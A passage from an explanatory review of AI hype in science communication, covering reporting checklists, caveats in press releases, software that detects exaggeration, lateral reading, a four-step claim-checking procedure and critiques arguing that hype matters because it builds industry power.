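| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | A partial match |

Most of this information belongs in the methods section, and no abstract has room for all of it. In the body of the paper, Alshomary and colleagues name the two small models they trained, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their automatic tests compared these with the original versions and with GPT-4o-mini. None of these models has a reasoning mode, so items 7 and 8 don't apply, but someone who reads only the abstract can't know that. The abstract could have named all three models in one short sentence.

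The problem in item 13 is larger, because the abstract's claim about social impact holds for only some of the general-purpose models in the tests. In the automatic tests, 23% of the fully trained models' questions were about the impact on society. That share was higher than for the original versions, but lower than the 41% for GPT-4o-mini with a detailed prompt. GPT-4o-mini asked few questions about the scientific background, so it was not the better interviewer overall.

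Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits item 1, item 5 or, where it applies, item 7. They estimate that complying would take about two sentences. However, their separate specification bases rejection on items 1 and 3, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The difference matters in the example of the law school's chatbot test, where the solicitor most needed the test date, because only the second rule would require authors to give it.

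The checklist is open for comment, and its effect is unknown. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they acknowledge that an improvement by then would not prove the checklist caused it.

### Advice and practice for researchers

Researchers can't list 13 items in an interview with a journalist. Wilson's 2025 guidance for language researchers covers three challenges, the first of which is words such as "learn" and "reason". Researchers should define these words or replace them with plainer ones. Wilson also advises tolerance of such language, since people talk about lamps and umbrellas in human terms too.

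The second challenge is unsustainable expectations. Earlier enthusiasm for AI ended in "winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. Wilson suggests talking about older successes, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, which show that research takes time to become useful. The third challenge is ethical failures, such as an experiment in which researchers secretly used a chatbot to try to persuade people on Reddit. Researchers discussing such a case should be ready to explain how the team could have reached its goal ethically, or why it should never have tried.

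This advice is sensible but untested. It may also conflict with the checklist, because Wilson cites an observation that performance figures put off public audiences. A researcher who acted on that might leave out "86% of 500 written cases" and say only that the model did well.

Some evidence supports the interviewer that Alshomary and colleagues built, but it doesn't show that the tool makes researchers more accurate. In their user study, computer science PhD students talked to each system for ten minutes and then wrote a summary for the public. Most preferred the trained interviewer, which they said helped them remember relevant content and put it in context.

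The team trained the interviewer on press releases, which it treated as examples of good communication and selected for plain language, scientific context and social impact, not for faithfulness to the paper. Press releases are often exaggerated, as the British studies found, so an interviewer trained on them could encourage researchers to exaggerate.

### Caveats in press releases

Press officers may fear that a caveat will bore readers. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested this concern in four experiments. In the first, people read nine short stories based on real press releases. Some stories ended with a general caveat about the need for more research, some added a specific reason for caution, and some had no caveat.

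The second experiment used nonsense caveats. For example, a story about testosterone and empathy ended with the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in a certain part of the brain, which doesn't limit the finding. Separate groups rated, from 0 to 100, how confident the researchers seemed and how interesting the story was.

| Addition to the story | Change in researchers' apparent confidence | Change in interest |
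|---|---|---|
| General caveat | −13.6 | −0.1 |
| Specific caveat | −18.9 | +0.4 |
| Nonsense caveat | −6.3 | −2.5 |

All three changes in confidence were statistically significant, but none of the changes in interest were. The result for general caveats is still compatible with a fall in interest of about four points, but a story's topic affects interest more. In the third experiment, stories on appealing topics scored ten points higher for interest than stories on dull topics, while caveats made a difference of less than one point.

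The fourth experiment was the one with trainee journalists mentioned earlier. It had only 29 participants, but they gave 628 reasons for their choices. Of the 323 reasons about releases with a caveat, only 17 related to caution.

Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. But given the nonsense result, readers seem to respond partly to the word "caveat" itself, so a press office could make a study sound modest without revealing its main weakness. The experiments also measured how cautious the researchers seemed, not whether readers believed the finding, so someone could rate the scientists as cautious and still be convinced that testosterone reduces empathy.

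Cautious wording may reduce sharing on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to rate the wording of 2.16 million tweets about research. When the same person's wording was one standard deviation less certain, the tweet got about 4% fewer retweets. This drop is far smaller than in the earlier invented example, where a caveat halved the number of reposts.

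The researchers then had ChatGPT write two versions of ten tweets, one certain and one uncertain, and showed them to 292 people. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions and expected them to interest others less. The experiment had no neutral version, so the gap could come from the exaggerated certainty as much as from the doubt. In one pair, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the benefit of a probiotic in the certain version, while the probiotic "might potentially" help in the uncertain one. Stavrova and colleagues also changed the main claim, whereas Bott and colleagues left it alone and added a sentence at the end. A plain claim followed by a caveat may therefore avoid most of the drop in interest and sharing.

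News stories are also more likely to include a caveat when the press release has one. Across 996 releases and 1,250 stories, Sumner and colleagues found that the odds were more than nine times as high. This is a correlation, and when Adams and colleagues altered press releases in a trial, most stories still left out the caveat.

### Labels and newsroom habits

A label is harder to overlook than a sentence near the end of a press release. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that connects journalists with scientists, encourages press officers to label each release with the type of evidence, whether the paper has passed peer review, and whether the subjects were people, animals or cells. These categories suit medicine better than machine learning, so a useful label for the Model M release might be "Preprint. Benchmark test of one model. Written cases, no patients."

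A label can't explain why a result is uncertain. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* warns that stock phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed" can still leave readers too sure of a result. Experiments by Bott and colleagues partly support this, because specific caveats conveyed more caution than general ones. Even with a label, the Model M release would need a sentence about the ban on reference tools.

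*Science Editing* (2021), a handbook for editors, recommends working out where a study falls in the slow process of research before deciding how to present it. Newsrooms may not keep up such habits. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words that express scientific uncertainty in coverage from the start of the Covid pandemic and from its declared end. Specialist science outlets kept using these words often, but general outlets went back to their pre-pandemic level.

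### Software that detects exaggeration

Comparing every release with its paper by hand takes hours, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Find the sentence that gives the main finding in the paper's abstract, and the matching sentence in the release.
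2. Rate the strength of each: 0 for no relationship, 1 for a correlation, 2 for a possible cause ("may prevent") and 3 for a definite cause ("prevents").
3. Compare the ratings. If the release has the higher number, it exaggerates. If it has the lower number, it understates.

If a paper reports that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes and the release announces that coffee prevents strokes, the ratings are 1 and 3, and the software flags the release.

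Wright and Augenstein built their test from the British press-release studies, whose human coders had already rated the claims. Of the 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts, the release made the stronger claim in 144, the weaker claim in 113 and an equally strong claim in 406. The researchers used 100 pairs for training and the rest for testing. They reported F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three outcomes. F1 combines the share of real cases the software finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that always answered "equally strong" would be right 61% of the time but score only about 25, because it would miss every claim that was stronger or weaker.

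Software that judged each pair of sentences directly scored 47. Software that rated the two sentences separately and compared the ratings scored 61, with the help of 4,500 extra training sentences. The correct answers also came from strength ratings, which gave the second method an advantage. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers had already picked out the right sentences.

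The software made most of its mistakes on causal claims. It was poor at distinguishing "may cause" from "causes" and did best when both texts reported only a correlation. Its scale also puts "can increase" and "might increase" at the same level, but people reading headlines take "can" as the stronger claim.

The underlying model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, so these scores are a poor guide to what software could do in late 2026. Stavrova and colleagues provide one later comparison, for a program that rates how certain a sentence sounds. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 on news and abstracts but only 0.42 on tweets (1 would be perfect agreement), even though they had chosen tweets at the two extremes, which should have made agreement easier.

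Better models alone won't make this method suitable for AI news, because the important change in machine learning stories is often a missing qualifier. For example, "Model M outscored 20 doctors who had no reference tools" and "AI outscores doctors" are about equally strong on a causal scale. Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, proposes the broader approach of matching two texts that discuss the same finding and measuring what changed. A useful detector for AI news would list the conditions in the paper and check whether each one is still in the story. The VERSIO-AI items would be a good starting list.

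### Lateral reading

Readers can also check a source themselves through lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to search other sites for information about whoever is behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford described the technique after watching people evaluate websites. Professional fact-checkers left a page quickly, while many students and even historians stayed and judged it by its appearance.

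In a later study by Wineburg's group across an American school district, students who had six lessons on the technique became better at judging online sources than students in comparable classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between teachers may explain part of the gain. Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a lighter version in two online experiments with more than 5,000 people. A pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques helped people judge scientific claims, but only when they didn't know the source.

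Lateral reading works well against content farms, because a quick search may show that the supposed newspaper is unknown. It is less useful against a respected source. A reader who looked up the University of California, Berkeley would learn that it is an excellent university, but not that the headline about ten minutes of AI use was misleading.

The tone of a claim about AI doesn't show whether it is accurate, so readers still have to check it. Aaronson's careful post on the encryption rumours, for instance, had a title made entirely of swearing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on AI education, points out that a person with real insight into AI may use the same urgent language and sweeping comparisons as someone spreading hype. It suggests that lessons on using AI should also cover how to judge claims about it.

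### A short procedure for checking a claim

A reader with a few minutes can do the following:

1. Find the paper, or the company's own announcement. If there is neither, treat the claim as a rumour.
2. Recover the missing qualifiers, especially the task, the comparison group and what people or models could use.
3. Check which model the researchers tested and when, then compare it with what is available now.
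4. Count independent sources. Ten stories based on one press release count as one.

In a list of new papers, the title *LLMs as Science Journalists* (January 2026) works like a headline. On its own, it seems to mean that chatbots now report science news.

The first step corrects that, because the paper shows that the models only ask questions and the researcher does the explaining. At the second step, the reader finds that the evidence comes from ten-minute conversations with PhD students and from automatic tests in which another language model played the researcher. At the third step, the reader finds that those tests used small models released in 2024, so a current chatbot might do better with no special training. At the fourth step, the reader finds only one source, the team that built the tool.

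An accurate headline, though longer and duller, might be "Computer science students prefer AI interviewer when practising how to explain research". The four-step procedure is untested as a whole, and it won't reveal invented data. A careful reader could have applied all four steps to the materials-science preprint that MIT disowned and still believed it.

### The objection that accuracy is the wrong goal

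All of these remedies assume that hype does harm by misinforming people. Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang reject that assumption in their October 2026 paper. They argue that hype does harm by building the industry's power. If so, teaching people how AI works leaves that power in place. They recommend undermining the legitimacy of those who promote hype and organising people to pursue other plans for AI.

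*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) supports part of this argument. It holds that articles, posts and keynote talks help create the urgency they appear to report, so hype is more than a distortion of a neutral description. If so, even an accurate story can add to the industry's power. For example, a correct report of a real breakthrough might convince a minister that AI is unstoppable and that regulating it is pointless.

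But people who want to resist a product still have to decide what to resist and why. Suppose a hospital plans to replace some of its doctors with Model M. Staff could object that the test used written cases and that the doctors in it couldn't use their reference tools. If a later trial with real patients went well, that objection would fail, and staff who had dismissed the model as hype would be unprepared. They might still have good arguments about accountability or jobs, but they would need to know that their argument about performance no longer held.

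Precise language can also weaken the industry's position. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* describes Emily Bender's argument that companies use the benefits of narrow, well-defined tools to justify building "everything machines". That is harder to do when people name the tool that produced the benefit. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) links treating AI as a single thing to the concentration of power, and recommends naming exact tools and improving AI literacy among the public, officials and journalists. Canada launched a national literacy programme in September 2026, and Britain and Singapore have their own.

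The early studies that paper cites found that AI literacy went with less anxiety, but they didn't show that it improved judgement. Green and his co-authors might not count calmer users as progress. They are also right that knowledge doesn't give people power. The residents of a town could understand what a planned data centre would do and still have no vote on it. Accurate beliefs would help them decide whether to oppose it, but they would need political organisation to stop it. Green and his co-authors draw their tactics from existing movements, so people evidently use them, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.
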